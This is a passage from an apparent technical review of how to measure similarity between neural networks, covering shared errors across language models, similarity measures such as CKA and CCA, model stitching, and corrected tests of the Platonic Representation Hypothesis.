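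Tieman and Markou accounted for wrong options that tempt many models. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated chance agreement from the wrong answers that the other 36 gave to the same questions. They also measured the similarity of the pair's replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts by testing how well the replies compressed together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers, although the average correlation between dissimilarity and shared errors was only −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning. Some shared errors are therefore specific to particular pairs of models, which bad questions alone would not explain.

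It is less clear that models are becoming more alike over time. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to open questions, such as naming a colour. Newer releases from the six main providers tended to give less unusual answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and unusualness. But when the comparison kept small models and flagships apart, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which is not statistically significant.

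Models from the same family, meaning one developer's line of models, have more correlated errors than models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, *Hidden Clones* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all found a gap:

| Source | Task | Error correlation within families | Across families |
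|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Questions for models that handle images and text | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen | Mixed mathematics and knowledge questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder knowledge questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Gorbett and colleagues took the verdicts in this comparison from the models' activations, using simple linear classifiers, but errors in the models' written answers were about as correlated overall. They also show why choosing a different family helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and an error correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

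$$p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

With error rates of 10%, reducing $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Independent errors would give 1%.

Knowing how often each model fails, and how often each pair fails together, does not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. Model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, and model B on 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If C is wrong on 2 and 3 instead, they never all fail on the same question. In both cases, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair shares exactly one error.

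Chen found that models can all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% excludes the prediction.

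### Inputs outside the test set

Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree only because the test inputs are easy, and that their outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, as in "(())". Every string in the training and ordinary test data satisfied both rules or neither. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy, so any two agreed on at least 98% of the test strings.

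The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest correctly. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected most of them. Which rule a network with two or three layers followed depended on its training settings and random seed. A second population of 79 transformers, trained to turn English statements into questions, split between two grammatical rules in the same way.

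The researchers had deliberately made the training data ambiguous, and networks trained on ordinary data may split this way less often. But more test strings of the original kind would never have revealed the difference, so a useful comparison needs inputs on which the plausible rules give different answers.

Small changes to familiar inputs can also reveal differences between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured how often one can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's answer. Across 10 seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart.

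### The function of a part

Comparing the functions of subnetworks shows how each network divides up the work, which its final output does not reveal. These two networks both compute $|x|$, the size of a number without its sign:

- Network C: $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$
- Network D: $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$

For positive inputs, the second part of C is always zero and the second part of D never is. Two networks can also have the same parts but different outputs. If C subtracted its second part instead of adding it, both parts would be unchanged but the network would output $x$.

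Unlike a whole network's outputs, a part's outputs usually have no fixed meaning, so the researcher must again decide which differences to ignore. One way around this is the logit lens, which applies a language model's final prediction step to an earlier layer. Kishino and colleagues used it to treat the network up to each layer as a separate model with its own next-token predictions. They compared 50 models and found that predictions changed from layer to layer in similar ways in models of the same type. But the early layers' predictions were very noisy, so the method works better for later layers.

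Stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trains a small connecting layer between them, and measures how much accuracy drops. A small drop suggests that the late layers can use what the early layers produce. But Klabunde and colleagues note that the result depends on the connecting layer's design and position, and a powerful enough connecting layer could do part of the task itself.

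Studying a network's parts may also reveal differences that ordinary testing misses. Some of the one-layer networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained classified the unfamiliar strings by checking only whether the first bracket was an opening one. This rule misclassifies half of the incorrect strings in ordinary testing, so the networks could not have relied on it there. The researchers suggest that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the rest of the network suppresses on familiar inputs, though they inferred this from the networks' behaviour and did not isolate the circuit. If they are right, two networks could give the same answers throughout a test even though only one contains such a circuit.

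## Measuring the similarity of internal representations

The neurons of two hidden layers have no shared labels, unlike the classes or tokens of an output layer. A measure of representational similarity therefore has to ignore some differences between layers. The common measures don't all ignore the same ones, so two layers can look identical by one measure and unrelated by another.

### Two matrices over the same inputs

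Researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives an $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$ and an $n \times p_2$ matrix $Y$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the numbers of neurons in the two layers. Matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ come from the same input, but matching columns need not represent corresponding neurons. Most measures first centre each column by subtracting the neuron's mean, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations does not change the result.

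Suppose that two layers of two neurons each process four photographs:

| Photograph | $X$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat by day | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Cat by night | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Dog by day | (1, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Dog by night | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |

In both layers, the first neuron separates day from night and the second separates cats from dogs. The points in $X$ form a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high, and the points in $Y$ form the same rectangle stretched to a width of 6.

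### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of $X$'s neurons and a weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If $p_1$ is the smaller width and $\rho_i$ the correlation of the $i$-th pair, a common summary is

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p_1}.$$

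The columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of $X$, and $Q_Y$ is defined the same way for $Y$. In the example, the columns are already perpendicular, so dividing each by its length gives $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$. This removes the stretch and makes the two matrices equal, so the score is 1.

CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including rotations and unequal stretches. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights could undo any such transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) objects that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions where activations vary most. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation,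 a common step that rescales each neuron separately, is an invertible linear transformation that changes how a network behaves.

CCA also has a practical problem when there are few inputs relative to neurons. Any triangle can be turned into any other by a linear transformation and a shift, so with three inputs and two neurons, CCA gives a perfect score to any two layers whose points don't lie on a line. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations can't distinguish representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. Two variants of CCA give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA drops directions that contribute little variance, and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the original activations it accounts for.

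### Centred kernel alignment

Instead of matching neurons, we can compare how each layer arranges the inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, which is large when the layer represents both strongly and in similar directions. Linear CKA measures how well this matrix agrees with $YY^\top$. For centred activations, it equals

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

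In the example, all three products are diagonal: $X^\top X$ has entries 4 and 16, $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 16, and $Y^\top X$ has 12 and 16. The score is therefore

$$\frac{12^2 + 16^2}{\sqrt{4^2+16^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+16^2}} = \frac{400}{16.5 \times 39.4} \approx 0.62.$$

Linear CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, but it can change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. The kind of animal accounts for 80% of the variance in $X$, while the time of day accounts for 69% in $Y$, so the two layers' highest-variance directions don't match.

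Because of this weighting, a high score may also reflect only a few large directions. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random weights, the 64-neuron layers before the output shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

### Distances and neighbours

McCann used the orthogonal Procrustes method to find the best rotation between two Pythia models. The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection. Its square is

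$$d^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For the rectangles this is $20 + 52 - 2(12 + 16) = 16$. No rotation brings them closer together, so each of the four points stays 2 away from its partner. Researchers often scale both matrices to a norm of 1 first, which makes the measure ignore uniform scaling and reduces $d^2$ here to 0.26.

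Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists how dissimilar each pair of inputs is in each of two layers, then correlates the two lists. The result depends on the measure of dissimilarity. With Euclidean distance, the photographs that differ only in time of day are 2 apart in $X$ and 6 apart in $Y$, those that differ only in animal are 4 apart in both, and those that differ in both are 4.5 and 7.2 apart, so the correlation is only 0.04. Many researchers instead use 1 minus the correlation between the two inputs' activations. Rotating a layer's activations can change this measure, because it subtracts each input's mean over the neurons, as LayerNorm does.

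Neighbour overlap uses only which inputs are close together. If $S_i$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in $X$, and $T_i$ the corresponding set in $Y$, it is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert S_i \cap T_i\rvert.$$

In $X$, the nearest neighbour of the cat by day is the cat by night, while in $Y$ it is the dog by day. The nearest neighbours of the other three photographs also differ between the layers, so with $k = 1$ the score is 0. With $k = 2$ the score is 1, because in both layers each photograph's two nearest neighbours are the ones that share either its animal or its time of day.

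| Measure | Changes it ignores, apart from shifts | Score for the rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.62 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.26 (0 means identical) |
| RSA with ordinary distances | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.04 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 1$ | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 0 |

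The scores of 1, 0.62 and 0 are all correct because they measure different kinds of similarity, so calling these layers "similar" or "dissimilar" tells a reader very little unless the measure is named. CCA gives 1 because a linear classifier can read the animal and the time of day perfectly from either layer. CKA is lower, at 0.62, because a different one of these two properties dominates in each layer. The neighbour overlap of 0 means that a search for the most similar photograph would always return a different first result depending on which layer was used.

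### Model stitching

None of these scores depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations, whereas stitching measures how well another network's late layers can use them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the loss in performance, or stitching penalty, as

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

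where $B_{\le\ell}$ is network $B$ up to layer $\ell$, $A_{>\ell}$ is the rest of network $A$, and $s$ is the small map that connects them. Training changes only $s$, which is usually linear. In networks that process images with convolutions, $s$ applies the same linear map at every position in the image, so it can't rearrange the picture. For the rectangles, dividing the first neuron of $Y$ by 3 gives $X$ exactly, and the penalty is zero.

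Stitching differs from the geometric scores in three useful ways. First, it disregards activations that don't matter for the task. If we added 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer, CKA would fall, but a stitch could give them zero weight. Second, the result is measured in accuracy, so a penalty of 3 percentage points means that the network loses that much accuracy when its early layers are replaced. Third, stitching network A's early layers into network B can give a different result from stitching B's into A. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers trained on 25,000 photographs improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round.

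Bansal and colleagues also stitched pairs of image classifiers with different random starting weights. The error rose by at most about 3 points at any layer, although CKA was near 0 in some cases. A classifier trained with labels could also use layers from networks trained without labels, though its error rose by up to 5 points. As a control, they stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, which raised the error substantially, especially at later layers.

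A high geometric score does have consequences for stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching using kernel alignment, which CKA is based on. But a low score doesn't rule out a perfect stitch, as the rectangles show.

### How a stitch can mislead

A good stitch shows that the late layers can use the transformed activations, but it doesn't show that the two networks rely on the same information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) demonstrated this with coloured images of handwritten digits. One network had learned to classify the background colour and another the shape of the digit. On images where each digit had its own background colour, the digit network worked at least as well with the colour network's early layers as with its own.

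The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network that had seen only greyscale digits. The stitched network sorted the patches into ten classes with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on its own task. The researchers also fed random noise, in the form of clusters of random vectors with one cluster per class, into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 97% to 100% from the third block of layers onwards, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs.

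The likely explanation is that a linear map can move well-separated clusters to where the later layers expect each class, whatever the clusters represent. In support of this, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. This worked especially well in the later layers. The untrained network that Bansal and colleagues used wouldn't reveal the problem, because it presumably doesn't separate the classes into clusters.

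The map can also achieve high accuracy by giving the late layers activations they never normally receive. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that stitching small image classifiers gave surprisingly high accuracy, even from late layers into much earlier ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, investigated the cause. They compared layers within a single network, where a measure should rate every layer as most similar to itself. CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance always did. Stitches trained for accuracy did so only 64% of the time in ResNet-18, a ResNet with eight blocks, and 24% of the time in a small image transformer. Separate detectors could usually tell the stitched activations from ordinary ones, often perfectly, although the network still classified the images well.

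Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which fits the map without using the task at all. The map minimises the distance between the stitched activations and those that the receiving network would have produced itself:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert s(B_{\le\ell}(x)) - A_{\le\ell}(x)\big\rVert_F.$$

They measure accuracy only after that. Direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself, but it also penalises differences that the late layers would have ignored.

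Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching isn't enough either. They trained a network on photographs with a few added pixels whose colour indicated the class, and stitched it into an ordinary classifier. In the deep layers, every standard way of fitting the stitching map, including direct matching, gave high similarity.

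Their solution uses images that the first network can't tell apart. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until the first network represents it almost exactly like a given photograph. They then fit the map on such images, using the second network's responses to them as targets. If both networks ignore the same differences, the second network also represents the artificial image like the photograph, and the map works on ordinary photographs. Otherwise, the map learns the wrong targets and fails on ordinary photographs. With this change, similarity to the network that relied on the coloured pixels quickly fell to chance, while networks that differed only in seed remained much more similar. The method has so far been tried only on image classifiers, and no way of fitting the map was best for every architecture.

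Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity consider it good evidence of a difference, since training for accuracy is so permissive. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a suitable map. They had trained their own stitches on harder data for only 20 passes, without adjusting the settings. A failure is more convincing if the same training procedure can stitch each network to itself.

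### Studies that compare the measures

There is no independent record of how similar two networks really are, so each comparison of measures has to assume an answer. Kornblith and colleagues assumed that a layer's closest match in a network with a different seed should be the layer in the same position. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with other architectures:

| Measure | Ten-layer image classifier | ResNet-18 | Small image transformer |
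|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Procrustes distance | not tested | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Stitching trained for accuracy | not tested | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching by direct matching | not tested | 66.4% | 11.9% |

Random guessing would give 12.5% among ResNet-18's eight blocks and 8.3% among the transformer's twelve, so PWCCA did no better than chance. CKA's large advantage mostly disappeared in the transformer. But neighbouring transformer layers may be almost the same, because each only adds to the residual stream, and in that case choosing an adjacent layer would hardly be a mistake.

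*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on models for images, language and graphs. Some tests checked whether a measure could separate groups of networks trained differently, for example with random labels or with a shortcut that gave away the answer. Others checked whether differences in representation between seeds correlated with differences in output. No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models.

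The results varied even within one type of test. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at separating ResNet-18 networks that relied on a shortcut to different degrees, but only 0.38 on the same type of test for the language model BERT, where the best measure scored 0.64. Rescaling also changed the results. Procrustes distance scored 0.86 at separating BERT models trained with different shares of random labels when the researchers only centred the activations, but 0.49 when they also scaled the matrices to the same norm.

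Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, asked how well each measure separates families of models. They took 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them by architecture and by whether training had used labels. For each measure, they compared the similarities within families with those between families:

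$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean similarity and $\sigma^2$ its variance. A $d'$ of 3 means that the two averages are three typical standard deviations apart.

| Measure | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons | 3.59 |
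| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the methods that fit a map between representations, separation fell as the map became more flexible. It was highest for pairing neurons, lower for rotation, and lowest for arbitrary linear maps. RSA and linear CKA scored almost the same, and Wu and colleagues note that they are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring.

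The ranking doesn't mean that RSA is the most accurate measure of similarity. If all good image models make the same information available to a linear classifier, a measure of that information should fail to separate the families. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low scores reflect this shared information or a weakness of the measures. They also combined all seven measures by strengthening the links between models that several measures supported, which raised $d'$ to 12.42. The combined score is useful for sorting models into groups, but not for identifying which property two models share.

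### Choosing a measure, layer, inputs and sample size

The choice of measure should depend on which differences matter. Linear regression or CCA can test whether two layers contain the same linearly readable information. CKA or RSA can test whether the same properties are equally prominent in both. Neighbour overlap suits uses such as search, where only the closest matches count. Stitching can test whether one network could use another's layer, preferably with direct matching as a check, since the stitching map is trained for accuracy. When there is no more specific aim, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard similarity, a close relative of neighbour overlap, for image models. If two measures with different invariances disagree, the disagreement can show how the representations differ. For example, a high CCA score with a low CKA score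 suggests that one is stretched more in some directions than in others relative to the other, as with the rectangles.

For networks with the same architecture, the obvious choice is to compare layers in the same position. When architectures differ, many researchers use the last layer before the output, as Wu and colleagues did, because every model has one. But this layer depends heavily on the training task. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar early layers but not similar late ones, so comparing only a late layer can make two networks look less alike than they are. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match avoids an arbitrary choice, but the highest similarity score rises by chance as the number of pairs grows. In a transformer, the researcher must also decide whether to use one token's activations or an average over tokens.

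Test inputs from the data that both networks were trained on show how they handle familiar material. Using different inputs may change the result. When Wu and colleagues switched from ImageNet to the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, the supervised models still formed the same groups, but the groupings of models trained without labels changed. As with outputs, inputs on which two suspected strategies would differ are especially useful. If a measure fits a map, the map should be scored on inputs that were not used to fit it.

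The number of inputs matters most for CCA, which needs many more inputs than neurons. Wu and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of a comparison of brain recordings because there were too many measurement points for the 1,000 images. CKA works with fewer inputs than neurons, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that its score for unrelated layers rises with width and falls with sample size. Neighbour overlap depends much less on width, but the number of neighbours, $k$, has to suit the sample size. Ten neighbours are a tenth of 100 inputs but only a thousandth of 10,000, so keeping $k$ fixed while adding inputs makes the comparison more local.

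## Telling real convergence from chance similarity

Two tables of random numbers can reach a CKA score of 0.5, so that score alone doesn't show that two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. To interpret a score, a researcher needs a null baseline, which is the score the measure gives to unrelated representations. For some measures this baseline rises with network size, so it is especially important when testing the claim that networks become more alike as they grow and improve.

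### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known version of this claim is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and networks that learn from enough of them would come to represent the same world.

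Most of Huh and colleagues' own evidence uses neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, to test whether neighbouring pictures had neighbouring captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was due to noise or a real difference.

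"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are left for networks that can do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions over needlessly complicated ones.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every kind of sensor records each event without losing information. They consider networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. With ideal training, the dot product of two observations' representations is

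$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that dogs and leads each have a probability of 0.1, and that the two occur together with a probability of 0.05. The ratio is then $0.05/(0.1 \times 0.1) = 5$, whether a network learns about them from pictures or from words. Networks trained on either would therefore arrange the events in the same way.

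The assumption about sensors fails in practice because real captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions gave higher alignment. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across types of data but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly because the statistical model of reality that Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation that networks could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations, a worry that is easier to test.

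### How size inflates similarity scores

In the analysis by Gröger and colleagues, the effect of width comes from adding up many small accidents. Suppose that two layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons process $n$ inputs, and that every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron in one layer and any neuron in the other is zero. In a finite sample it is only close to zero, with an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. CKA uses the sum of these squares over all pairs of neurons, and if $\tilde{C}$ is the matrix of covariances, the expected sum is

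$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{C}\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

The linear CKA score between two random layers of equal width $d$ is about $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. The activations of trained networks vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers this chance score and makes it hard to predict from the width alone.

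Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the layers are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one layer has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the layers' width.

Depth matters when researchers search all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a high score, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304. If $M$ is the number of layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for unrelated networks is at most

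$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score by chance, $\sigma$ reflects how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. The bound grows slowly, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the number of independent chances is smaller than $M$. Even so, deeper networks have an advantage. They also tend to be wider, and larger networks are usually more capable, so these two effects alone could make capable networks look more alike.

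### Correcting a score by shuffling

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the number to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all layer pairs. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a bridge might be paired with the caption for a frog. Use the same shuffle for all of that network's layers.
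3. Recompute the same number, including the search for the best layer pair. Repeat this for $K$ different shuffles.
4. Sort $T_{\text{obs}}$ and the $K$ shuffled scores together, and take the score 95% of the way up as the threshold $t$. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom.
5. Compute the p-value, which measures how unusual the observed score would be if the networks were unrelated:

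$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}.$$

6. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - t}{1 - t},\, 0\right).$$

Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks' inputs but doesn't change either network's width, depth or activations. Suppose that two small networks score 0.44 with a threshold of 0.30, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. When the scores are rescaled so that the threshold is 0 and the maximum is 1, both pairs score 0.20, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.60 came entirely from the higher baseline.

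Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layer pair. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still favoured deeper networks. Repeating the search in every shuffle removed this bias and kept the false positive rate at or below the intended 5%. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in related groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to account for those groups.

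### The Aristotelian alternative

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with captions, using 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
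| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The correlations that remain for the first two measures are not negligible, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA did not increase systematically with model size. Calibration left the upward trend in neighbour overlap essentially unchanged. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to very close inputs showed no alignment after correction. Larger models were more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how near they placed them.

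From this they propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two representations with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but they can have the same neighbours without having the same overall geometry.

The correction weakens the original evidence less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA.

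Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that random numbers are a good guide to trained networks. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the directions for different attributes are closer to perpendicular in wider networks. This reduces interference between attributes, which could make wide networks more alike for a reason other than chance. But the shuffling correction doesn't assume that activations are random, because it measures the baseline from the networks' own activations. Similarity that comes from reduced interference should disappear when the inputs are shuffled, so it should still count in the calibrated score.

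### Searching among more pictures

Agreement on neighbours also depends on how many inputs are available. Among 1,024 varied pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. With more choice, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

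When a larger collection was searched, overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million here. But identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so Koepke and colleagues interpret the result as partial, coarse agreement. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so searching a larger collection does not by itself cause such a large drop.

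As the collection grew, the overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbours stayed stable if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues was really agreement about broad categories. With a million pictures, better language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but they did share more of their nearest 1%.

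Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pictures. It did not continue when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The trend continued in part when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense completion. They kept the vision model fixed in each comparison, which could limit alignment, though the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2. Nobody has yet repeated the test with vision and language models growing together.

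Defenders could reply that captions contain too little information, which Huh and colleagues had predicted would limit alignment. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even then, calibrated RSA between vision and language models was only 51–58% of its level between vision models. For CKA, the figure was 83–92%. The loss of a trend in CKA therefore doesn't mean that vision and language models have little global similarity.

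The CKA figure is higher because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, RSA between vision and language models reached 0.75. Adding the weaker directions lowered it to 0.55. The weaker directions held more than noise, because language models ordered the pictures within a category in very similar ways, as did vision models. But the order in language models differed from the order in vision models.

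### Structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions another part of the Aristotelian account. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only neighbour overlap keeps its trend, either difference could be the reason. To separate the two, You, Jang and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

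They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to keep adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups of inputs. The score is the share of links the two trees have in common.

In the rectangles used earlier to compare similarity measures, the tree for $X$ links the day and night photographs of each animal, then joins the cats to the dogs with one longer link. The tree for $Y$ links the cat and dog at each time of day, then joins day to night. The trees share two of their three links, although no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both layers. For $n$ photographs, unrelated trees would share $2/n$ of their links on average, which is half for four photographs and 0.2% for 1,024.

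You and colleagues applied this measure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with the same kind of shuffling correction. Every pair scored significantly above chance, and similarity generally increased with model size. They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

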